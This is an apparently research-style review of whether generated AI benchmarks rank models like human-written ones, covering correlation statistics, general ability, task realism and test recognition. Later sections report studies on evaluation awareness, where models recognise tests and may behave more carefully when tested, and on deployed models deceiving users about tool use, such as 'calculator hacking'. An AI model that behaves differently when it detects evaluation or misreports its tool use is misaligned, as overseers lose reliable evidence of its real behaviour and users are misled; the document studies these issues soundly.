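Flaws in how a held-out test is run can also distort its results. Claude Opus 4.7 was both one of the agents and one of the held-out models, so it appeared in nine of the 24 possible held-out pairs for its own benchmarks. If its tasks suited it and it also ranked highly on the reference, its held-out accuracy would be higher, which might help explain why its accuracy on SWE-bench was higher for held-out pairs than for visible ones. Its verifier for that benchmark also stored verdicts by task and model name, and could apply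 old verdicts to new answers without checking whether the answers had changed. In one GPT-5.4 run, the label for Kimi-K2.5, a visible model, actually pointed to Kimi-K2.6, which was supposed to be held out.

Three held-out models are too few for a precise result, since they form only three pairs. All three tied on Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench substitute, so it ranked none of the pairs correctly. A better test would hold out ten or more models from different companies, with a range of ability similar to that of the models buyers will choose between. The benchmark's makers should run this test only once, because if they compare several drafts on the held-out models and publish the best, they have used those models for tuning.

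### Other comparisons for agents and conversations

There is still little evidence for other kinds of agent task. In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) note that earlier checks of whether generated tests preserve rankings mainly covered standard language tasks. They offer software for comparing real and generated tasks for agents that use tools. Its measures include the Spearman correlation between agents' rankings on the two sets and the average difference in their success rates. The software also compares which tools the tasks require, how many calls they take and in what order, because the rankings could match even if the two sets required different work.

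*AgentSearchBench* (2026) covers a narrower problem, finding an AI agent that suits a given request. It reports that search methods scored lower on realistic requests than on generated ones but kept their relative order. Realistic requests were harder partly because the pool of agents did not always contain a suitable one. Like the first experiment on retrieval-augmented systems, it compared search methods rather than models that write answers.

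*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a test that replayed 30 emotional-support conversations between people, with a language model in the supporter's place. All three models that also had scores on the generated version did worse on the replayed conversations, by 0.94 points on average. The researchers call the rank correlation moderate, but with three models a single swap between neighbours lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.5. The replay was also artificial, because the other person's lines stayed fixed and could respond to something the model had not written.

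Some researchers have models grade the tasks directly instead of using leaderboards. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* does this with customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, written by five models of different strength. Judges scored each task from 1 to 10 on whether the expected behaviour fitted the customer's request and the company's policy. Tasks written by stronger models generally scored higher. Common faults in the generated airline tasks included invented steps, missing confirmations and actions the policy forbids.

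The same judges gave the human-designed airline tasks in τ³-bench average scores of 3.5 to 5.3, about as low as the scores for tasks by the two weakest writers. The scores are low partly because τ³-bench usually specifies only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, while the generated tasks spell out the steps. They may therefore reflect a less detailed answer key rather than worse tasks.

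## Why unlike benchmarks can rank models alike

Even the closest matches between generated and human-written tests don't prove that the two cover the same ground. A test of tax law and a test of chemistry have no questions in common, yet both will usually place a strong language model above a weak one. The argument has four steps:

1. Some models are better than others at almost everything, so models differ in general ability.
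2. Most benchmarks reward general ability, whatever their subject.
3. Two benchmarks with different content can therefore rank models in much the same order.
4. So a matching ranking is not enough to show that two benchmarks have similar content.

### How closely unrelated benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks in its database and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and only 0.11 lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's shorter account of the analysis, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives the number of benchmarks as 15.

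These correlations probably overstate how closely the benchmarks agree on current models. Epoch AI required only five shared models per pair of benchmarks, and some of its benchmarks cover models released years apart. METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, includes results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI notes that such a wide range of models raises the correlations.

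Studies with more models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Factor analysis identifies a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. Here, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and correlated above 0.76 with every benchmark.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied twelve benchmarks, including four economic ones that imitate paid work or tasks with software tools. Across 96 models and settings, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

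If two benchmarks x and y share nothing except general ability g, their expected correlation is a simple product:

r(x, y) = r(x, g) × r(y, g)

Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.9 with general ability will therefore correlate at 0.81 with each other. If each correlates at only 0.76, the lowest value in the study of 156 models, they will still correlate at 0.58 with each other. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows how benchmarks on unrelated subjects can agree strongly.

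### One ability or many improvements at once

A common factor is a statistical summary and doesn't prove that a single ability causes the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares the question of whether one does with the long dispute over general intelligence in people. People's scores on different mental tests may rise together because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills, or because the skills strengthen one another as they develop. Language models' scores may also rise together because the models learn from much of the same text and because newer models tend to be better at everything.

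Model size and release date seem to explain much of the dominant factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor on a public leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size. Zhu used release dates instead, because developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models. Release date explained about half the variation in the dominant factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty interval for this drop included zero.

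Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second. The main component captured about half the variance in scores. The next component, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively strong on agent tasks and relatively weak on vision and advanced mathematics.

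Similar rankings don't show that two benchmarks measure the same ability, even when developers improve each ability separately. If each new model is better at both mathematics and legal knowledge, a mathematics test and a law test will both rank newer models above older ones.

But the common factor may be getting weaker. In Krakauer's data, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. If developers specialise more, unrelated benchmarks will agree less, and a close match between two leaderboards will become better evidence of shared content.

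### Benchmarks that don't reward general ability

Some safety and behaviour benchmarks don't follow this pattern. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on over-refusal tests, which penalise refusing harmless ones. A very cautious model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, however capable it is.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness and ran them on the same 15 models. In one test, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Over the eight tests with reliable scores, the average Spearman correlation between tests was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for noise.

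Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which counted as zero. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every game in which it had to trick its partner into saying a secret word. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34. The kind of persuasion may matter too. Five tests of rational persuasion correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, while three tests of manipulation did so at only 0.03. With so few tests, this difference could be due to chance.

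Agreement between two benchmarks is more informative when general ability can't explain it. The con-artist test had a correlation of −0.04 with general ability, so a generated benchmark that closely reproduced its ranking would have to share something else with it, such as the type of task or the handling of refusals.

### The baseline a generated benchmark has to beat

Suppose a generated coding benchmark has a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with a human-designed one. By Epoch AI's figures, a mathematics benchmark might well correlate just as strongly with the human-designed one. The tester should therefore run the same models on a third benchmark with an unrelated subject. The generated benchmark's correlation with the human-designed one counts as evidence of shared content only if it is higher than the unrelated benchmark's.

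Suppose the human-designed and generated benchmarks in the invented example both test accounting, and a chess benchmark ranks the same eight models M2, M1, M4, M3, M5, M6, M7, M8. The chess benchmark's Spearman correlation with the human-designed benchmark is 0.95, higher than the generated benchmark's 0.79. The correlation of 0.79 is therefore weak support, by itself, for the generated accounting questions.

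The unrelated benchmark should have a similar format and number of tasks to the generated one. Otherwise it may agree less with the reference only because it is noisier or scores answers differently. Majurski and Matuszek found a correlation of 0.83 between questions generated from textbooks and six MMLU-Pro subjects. This would be stronger evidence of shared content if questions generated from unrelated textbooks agreed less with those subjects.

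A tester would need about 85 models to show that a correlation of 0.79 is statistically significantly higher than the baseline of 0.68. This assumes that every model takes all three benchmarks and that the generated and unrelated benchmarks also correlate at 0.68. Most of the published comparisons of generated and human-written tests used 13 models or fewer.

### Removing general ability with partial correlation

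Partial correlation estimates how strongly two benchmarks would agree among models of equal general ability. It subtracts the agreement that general ability would produce and rescales the rest:

r(x, y | g) = (r(x, y) − r(x, g) × r(y, g)) / √((1 − r(x, g)²)(1 − r(y, g)²))

Suppose a generated benchmark and a human-designed one correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.85 with general ability. The numerator of their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is 0.80 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 0.035, and the partial correlation is 0.15. If the two benchmarks correlated at 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.59. A modest rise in the ordinary correlation can therefore raise the partial correlation a lot.

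The tester needs a score for general ability. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The score must leave out the two benchmarks being compared, because otherwise it would contain part of the agreement the tester wants to measure.

Dementaviciute and colleagues instead measured general ability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The test about eating less meat correlated at 0.56 with a test about changing opinions on social and political issues. The two tests correlated with general ability at 0.63 and 0.90, so they would correlate at about 0.57 (0.63 × 0.90) if general ability were all they shared. General ability can therefore account for all of the agreement, and the partial correlation controlling for it was −0.01.

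Controlling for general ability can also reveal agreement. The correlation between the meat test and a test in which models argue for a false claim rose from −0.11 to 0.39 after this control. Capable models did well on the meat test but often declined to argue for falsehoods, which hid what the two tests had in common. Across all 28 pairs of reliable tests, however, controlling for ability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the ability score with random orderings of the models, such a large drop was rare.

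Partial correlation removes too little of the effect of general ability if the ability score is noisy. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with true general ability and share nothing else, the correct partial correlation between them is zero. But if the tester's ability score has a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with each benchmark falls to 0.9 × √0.8, or about 0.80, and the partial correlation comes out at 0.46. Testing more models makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found that such false positives were most common with large samples and moderate reliability, and that their rate sometimes approached 100%.

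A narrow ability score causes the same problem. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which measures creativity, reports that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains. After adjustment for scores on a test of analogies between strings of letters, one factor still explained 76.8%. *AGC-Bench* concludes that creativity is not just reasoning. But a single test measures general ability imperfectly, so the remaining factor may still be largely general ability.

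Partial correlation can also remove too much. Reasoning is presumably part of general ability, so controlling for general ability removes some of what two reasoning benchmarks really share. A partial correlation near zero means the agreement provides no evidence of shared content beyond general ability, but it doesn't prove that the content is different.

### Same topic or same method

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a comparison that needs no score for general ability. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares the correlations. For example, a study might measure anxiety and sociability, each by questionnaire and by friends' ratings. The two measures of anxiety should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than the two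 questionnaires, which measure different traits (part of discriminant validity). If the questionnaires correlate more strongly, their scores may depend mainly on how people fill in questionnaires.

For generated benchmarks, the trait is the topic and the method is how the tasks are written. Generated law questions should rank models more like human-written law questions than like generated medical questions. General ability raises both correlations, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

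*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* provides the figures for such a comparison. Its benchmark suite, EconEvals, covers work activities from a US government list, such as writing computer code or maintaining medical records. For some activities, the researchers drew real queries from about 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots. They also had GPT-5-mini play a worker and write a prompt that would save time on the task. Ten models answered 50 queries per activity, and a model judge compared each answer with one from o3-mini.

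| | Same activity | Different activities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic and real queries | 0.67 | not reported |
| Synthetic queries on both sides | not reported | 0.86 |

The figures are average Spearman correlations. The 0.67 comes from 20 activities that had both kinds of query, and the 0.86 from comparing those activities with 20 others. EconEvals fails the test because changing the activity altered the ranking less than changing from synthetic to real queries did. The synthetic queries may share a style or level of detail that favours the same models whatever the activity. They may also call for more complete pieces of work, since the generator first tried to produce prompts that would save the most time.

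Noise is a rival explanation, since rankings from real queries may be much less reliable than those from synthetic ones. If the true rankings were identical for all activities and both kinds of query, the synthetic benchmarks would have a reliability of about 0.86. The real ones would then need a reliability of only 0.52 (0.67²/0.86) to produce the correlation of 0.67. Splitting each set of 50 real queries in half would test this. If noise were the whole explanation, the rankings from the two halves would correlate at only about 0.35.

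The available evidence points weakly against such low reliability. The researchers say that single-activity benchmarks built from real queries generally ranked models much like the average over all 143 activities with enough real queries, though each of those benchmarks was part of that average. All the correlations come from the same ten models, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.86 could differ for other models.

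In a separate comparison, synthetic benchmarks for 43 occupations had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. This time the researchers used a baseline, checking whether generic capability benchmarks predicted the GDPval scores equally well. The synthetic benchmarks did as well or better in most cases, but only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This is better evidence than the 0.67 correlation alone, but it may show only that the synthetic queries resemble office work in general. A stricter test would be whether the synthetic benchmark for lawyers predicts lawyers' GDPval scores better than the one for nurses does. The difference might be small, because rankings are so similar across activities.

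### What groups benchmarks together

Desai and colleagues made a broader comparison using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format distorted the results.

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed with each other as closely as with others of their own kind. Summarisation was the only capability that was distinct from the rest. So a generated reasoning benchmark that agrees with a human-designed one may be no more closely related to it than a knowledge test would be. By contrast, safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed weakly with others of the same kind, and some correlations were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution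 that these concepts may have several dimensions, so weak agreement need not mean that the benchmarks are badly made.

Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared scoring format sometimes raised the correlation between two benchmarks more than a shared concept did. When they distinguished multiple choice, exact matching of free answers and grading by a model judge, format had about twice the effect of concept. When they distinguished only between judge-graded benchmarks and all others, concept had no positive effect. A generated benchmark and its reference may therefore agree partly because both use a model judge.

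The same approach can reveal that a benchmark measures something other than its name suggests. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or just because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

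General ability could explain why knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agree so well, and Desai and colleagues did not control for it. The two groups of benchmarks might still separate after controlling for it. Desai and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the largest common component from every benchmark before comparing them.

### When a buyer only needs an ordering

Someone who only wants to know which models are better may not care why two leaderboards agree. If general ability determines how well models do bookkeeping, a ranking by general ability is also a good ranking for bookkeeping.

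Zhu's results support this reply. He hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The average did better than the three factors when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well. The 77% may be somewhat inflated, because the eleven benchmarks included the other three economic ones.

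But if general ability gives the right order, a buyer can look up an existing index, and a generated benchmark is worth making only if it adds something to that index. Zhu proposes two ways for benchmark makers to check this. They can adjust all scores for release date and see whether the new benchmark forms a factor of its own. They can also test whether several factors from the existing benchmarks predict its scores better than a single average does. The two checks gave conflicting results in Zhu's data, because the economic benchmarks formed no separate factor but several factors predicted their scores better than a single average did.

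A general ranking is also least useful for choosing among the best models, which often have similar general ability. In the persuasion study, the average correlation between tests was 0.00 among the five leading models, compared with 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran locally, which were mostly smaller and older.

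## What agreement shows about task realism

Two benchmarks can have more in common than a dependence on general ability and still not resemble the work they are meant to represent. For example, both may use the same artificial setting or accept the same incomplete answers. A task can also be realistic in one way and unrealistic in another.

### The parts of realism

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, ask benchmark makers to report four things separately: the activity a task represents, the setting in which the model works, the product it must leave behind, and the part of that product the score checks. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, distinguish the content a model receives, the task it performs and the context in which it performs it. Someone who wants to know how a model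 will do at work also needs to know whether the tasks are as varied and as hard as the real ones. Together these give five parts:

| Part of realism | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible content | The request could come up in real work | A customer phrases a refund request as a riddle |
| Faithful setting and tools | The model has the files, tools and obstacles a worker would have | The model gets the one relevant document instead of the whole archive |
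| Representative mix | Common tasks are common in the benchmark | Half the tasks concern a fault that occurs once a year |
| Realistic difficulty | Models succeed about as often as they would at work | The question gives away the answer |
| Matching success criteria | A pass means that the work would be accepted | The test passes any file that isn't empty |

A ranking coefficient uses only the models' ranks, so it measures none of these directly. Comparing average scores gives some information about difficulty, but only relative to the reference benchmark.

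### The same order with very different results

The *DataTrace* benchmark (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests whether agents can find the cause of a fault in a company's data systems. To make a synthetic task, a program breaks a working system in a known way, for example by renaming a column, and records what goes wrong further along. The agent sees only the symptom and has to find the source. Kwok and colleagues also tested three of the models on organic incidents, which come from real database problems.

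| Model | Accuracy, synthetic (128 attempts) | Accuracy, organic | Organic incidents solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.69 | 0.97 | 38 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.41 | 0.05 | 2 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0 of 40 |

Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, so Spearman's rho is 1, and the Pearson correlation is also high, at 0.92. But the accuracies differ by 28 percentage points on average. A company that wanted a cheap model to handle four incidents in ten might choose DeepSeek-V4-Flash because of its synthetic score, then find that it solves one in twenty.

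Three models are too few to show that synthetic tasks preserve rankings in general. A random order would match one time in six, and the rough confidence interval for rho can't be computed for three models because its formula divides by √(n − 3). The organic order is also partly uncertain, because if DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash were equally good, both successes would go to the same model about half the time. The only firm result about the order is that GPT-5.6 Sol leads on both sets, which would happen by chance one time in three.

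About 40 incidents are enough, however, to show that accuracy differs between the two sets. If the incidents are independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is 87% to nearly 100% on the organic set and 56% to 81% on the synthetic set. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it is 1% to 17% on the organic set and 26% to 54% on the synthetic set. The evidence that accuracy differs between the sets is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the models rank in the same order on both.

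The mix of faults probably explains some of the difference. In an earlier comparison with ten organic incidents and three older models, Kwok and colleagues found no overlap between the types of fault in the two sets. Almost all the organic incidents involved mistaken logic that produced wrong results without an error message, whereas the synthetic ones were structural faults, some of which triggered errors. The three models again ranked in the same order on both sets. Results on the synthetic tasks depend heavily on the type of fault. GPT-5.6 Sol found the cause, and inspected enough evidence for it, in every duplicate-key case but in only 8% of the renamed-column cases.

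Kwok and colleagues say their results don't establish that the synthetic tasks are representative. The organic set isn't a random sample of company incidents either, because the researchers needed reproducible faults with known fixes.

### Realistic changes that alter a ranking

More realistic tasks can also lower agreement by testing something the reference leaves out. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use a computer's command line. They looked for assumptions behind a successful attempt at a task, then changed the computer's setup so that one assumption no longer held. In one task, a hidden setting adds a folder name to every file in an archive, so the usual command for extracting a file fails. The instructions and tests stay the same, and the task remains solvable.

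Seven models attempted the original and changed versions of tasks from three collections. The correlations below are calculated from the success rates that Singh and colleagues list.

| Collection | Task pairs | Average success, original | Average success, changed | Spearman's rho |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84% | 53% | 0.79 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 64% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56% | 40% | 0.89 |

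On the Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini was 1.8 percentage points ahead of Kimi-2.6 in the original setup and 12.8 points behind in the changed one. The original lead is too small to show that the ranking truly reversed, but a swing of almost 15 points is hard to attribute to chance, and there was a similar swing of 17 points on Terminal-Bench 2. On TB-Lite, the gap between the two models hardly changed. The changed tasks also test how well a model recovers from a surprise, and models differ in this ability.

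A tester who used the original Endless Terminals tasks as the reference might conclude that the changed tasks were worse, even though they include a difficulty that real software often causes. As a set, though, the changed tasks are less representative of real work, because every one contains a surprise and most real work presumably doesn't.

Changing only the setting can affect scores too. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat websites that most people use and through the API, the programming interface that most benchmarks use. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the ranking of the systems could differ. The researchers couldn't confirm that each website ran exactly the same version of the model as the API, so the setting may not be the only cause.

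### When the reference is unrealistic

Most generated benchmarks and most human-designed ones test models through the API, so strong agreement between them doesn't show how well either predicts what website users will see. More generally, a generated benchmark that agrees with a flawed reference may have the same flaw.

Success criteria are a common weak point in benchmarks. Hua and colleagues examined the tests for all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a popular benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, an answer can contain wrong data and still pass. One task asks for a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Its six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and that a file with some content arrives in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. These findings don't show how often models submit wrong data. A generated benchmark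 with equally lenient tests could match the APEX-SWE ranking closely.

A reference benchmark can also have correct answers and still be a poor predictor of how models perform on real work. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites a finding by Alaa and colleagues that scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlate only weakly with models' clinical performance.

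Correcting a benchmark's individual questions may not make it better at predicting results on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 open models on four well-known tests of common sense and on revised versions meant to fix their faults. Their paper is also titled *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, but it is not the earlier one on customer-service tasks. Most revisions kept nearly the same ranking, and none consistently made the scores better at predicting results on eight other tasks, such as working out what a speaker implies. A model's rank on the common-sense tests differed from its rank on those tasks by about six places on average. Two random orders of 23 models would differ by 7.7 places on average, so the common-sense rankings were a poor guide. Some of the eight tasks had fewer than 70 items, so noise accounts for part of the difference.

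The limits on what agreement can pass on follow from the correlations themselves. If a generated benchmark correlates at r₁ with the reference, and the reference correlates at r₂ with performance at work, the generated benchmark's own correlation with performance at work must lie between

r₁ × r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁ × r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If the generated benchmark's correlation with the reference is r₁ = 0.9, and the reference's correlation with performance at work is r₂ = 0.6, then the generated benchmark's correlation with performance at work can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. It could be a much better guide to work than the reference, or close to useless. With r₂ = 0.3, the range is −0.15 to 0.69. Only perfect agreement between the two benchmarks removes the uncertainty, and the generated benchmark is then exactly as good a guide to work as the reference.

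### Asking raters about realism

The most direct check of whether tasks are realistic is to ask people who do the work. In a good design, they would rate a mix of generated and real tasks without knowing which were which. Published studies usually don't meet this standard.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had 100 people with AI experience rate 100 of the 904 scenarios in a benchmark of how models behave under pressure. Five people rated each scenario from 1 to 5, and the mean "overall realism" was 4.10. That score averages five qualities, including how clear the user's intent was (4.35) and how important it is for an AI to handle the situation well (4.23). The two qualities closest to realism scored lowest, at 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt and 3.86 for how likely it was in real use. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility partly to scenarios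 that deliberately attack the model. They report no ratings of real conversations, which might also have scored about 3.9.

To assess realism, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible each changed condition was and, separately, how faithfully the altered setup reproduced it. Over 345 task pairs, the means were 3.77 for plausibility and 4.44 for faithfulness, which suggests that the pipeline was better at building a condition than at choosing a likely one. Only 27 of the 345 conditions got the top plausibility score, reserved for well-documented or widely recognised problems. GPT-5.5 had also designed and built the changes, and it rated each one only once, so the ratings need confirmation from system administrators.

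Even perfect ratings of individual tasks don't show whether the mix of tasks is realistic, because a thousand plausible tasks can all be of a rare kind. Ratings can also miss differences in difficulty. In the study by Gill and colleagues, experts often preferred generated items that turned out to be easier and to rank some models differently.

### Comparing the tasks with logs of real use

Testers can use logs of real requests to check whether a benchmark's mix of tasks matches what people ask for. The mix alone can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of coding tasks and 50% of writing tasks, while model B succeeds on 60% and 65%. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each, A leads by 65% to 62.5%. If only a fifth of logged requests concern coding and the rest concern writing, weighting the results to match puts B ahead by 64% to 56%. Weighting can't make up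 for types of task that the benchmark lacks.

Some benchmarks draw their tasks from logs. WildBench's tasks come from over a million real conversations between users and chatbots, according to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026). But logs are rarely complete. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, and even they had to leave out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Logs also don't usually record whether the answer worked.

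### Whether models can recognise a test

If a person or model can reliably tell generated tasks from real ones, the generated tasks are unrealistic in some way. Williams and colleagues ran such a test on simulated tool results for coding agents. A GPT-5.4 judge saw the start of a real session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more material, including the original session and the matching version of the code, that rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

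Ordinary benchmarks are much easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional benchmarks as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often in the format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a harder mixture of 413 test records and 333 real ones. The models' AUROC, the probability of giving a random test record a higher "test" score than a random real one (with ties counting half), ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. Recognition also depended on which model had written the answers. Every judge rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so a benchmark could seem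 more realistic just because a different model took it.

The wording of the question also matters. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind records from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, it almost never answered that the motive was to measure a model, but when they asked where the same records came from, it usually identified a benchmark as the source. A record's content can therefore look like practical work even when other clues show that it comes from a test.

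A task can be useful even if a model recognises it as a test. Some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were requests for help with school assignments. Recognition matters most when it changes how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. This shows that the models carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they act on it. In a study of 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a model's ability to detect tests and its tendency to behave differently in them can diverge substantially.

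If models recognise both benchmarks as tests, agreement between the leaderboards can't reveal that the models behave differently when tested. Suppose a model is more careful whenever it notices a test. It will score higher on both the human-designed and the generated benchmark, and both scores will overstate how well it performs in everyday use.

### Predicting results in actual use

A stronger check is to predict what will happen in real use and compare the prediction with the result. Williams and colleagues did this for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often this behaviour appeared. After the new model's release, they measured the same behaviour in its real conversations.

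The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 84% of cases where the frequency of a tracked behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older evaluation covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the cases that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older evaluation 54%, little better than chance. The older evaluation also used prompts from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because they had caused trouble before, so the mix was unrepresentative and the predictions were poor even though the content was authentic.

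The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimated that with a perfect simulated environment, no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

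For GPT-5.4, the method also predicted only about as well overall as assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, because many rates had hardly changed. Simulations based on public data from WildChat worked less well than those based on OpenAI's own data, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. All of these results concern misbehaviour in one company's models. A benchmark of accounting would need to be checked against a different outcome, such as how many of a model's entries an accountant later has to correct.

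### What a failure to agree shows

A low correlation is informative once the tester has ruled out noise. To account for noise, *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that finds test items on the same skill in different benchmarks, calculates Kendall's tau between a benchmark's full ranking and the ranking from a small part of it. It then subtracts the tau between the full ranking and the ranking from the items found in other benchmarks. If the two taus are 0.85 and 0.80, small samples explain nearly all the disagreement. If they are 0.85 and 0.40, the two sets of items rank models differently, and a buyer can't substitute one for the other. This difference varied sharply between uses.

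Disagreement can be stronger evidence than agreement. Suppose that 90% of realistic generated benchmarks would agree with a sound human-designed one, and so would 70% of unrealistic ones, because general ability affects scores on all of them. A tester who starts with even odds that a benchmark is realistic should raise the probability only to 56% after finding agreement, but lower it to 25% after finding disagreement. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) similarly says that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning" in the mildest test of a leaderboard, which checks whether its ranking holds on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

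This calculation assumes that the reference is sound. Without that assumption, disagreement shows only that the two benchmarks aren't interchangeable, and the tester needs outside evidence to find out which one is flawed. Gevers and Daelemans had such evidence for WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and WinoWhat, a paraphrased version meant to improve it. The two ranked models differently. WinoGrande's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the results of a separate task about characters' false beliefs, while WinoWhat's had a correlation of only 0.35.
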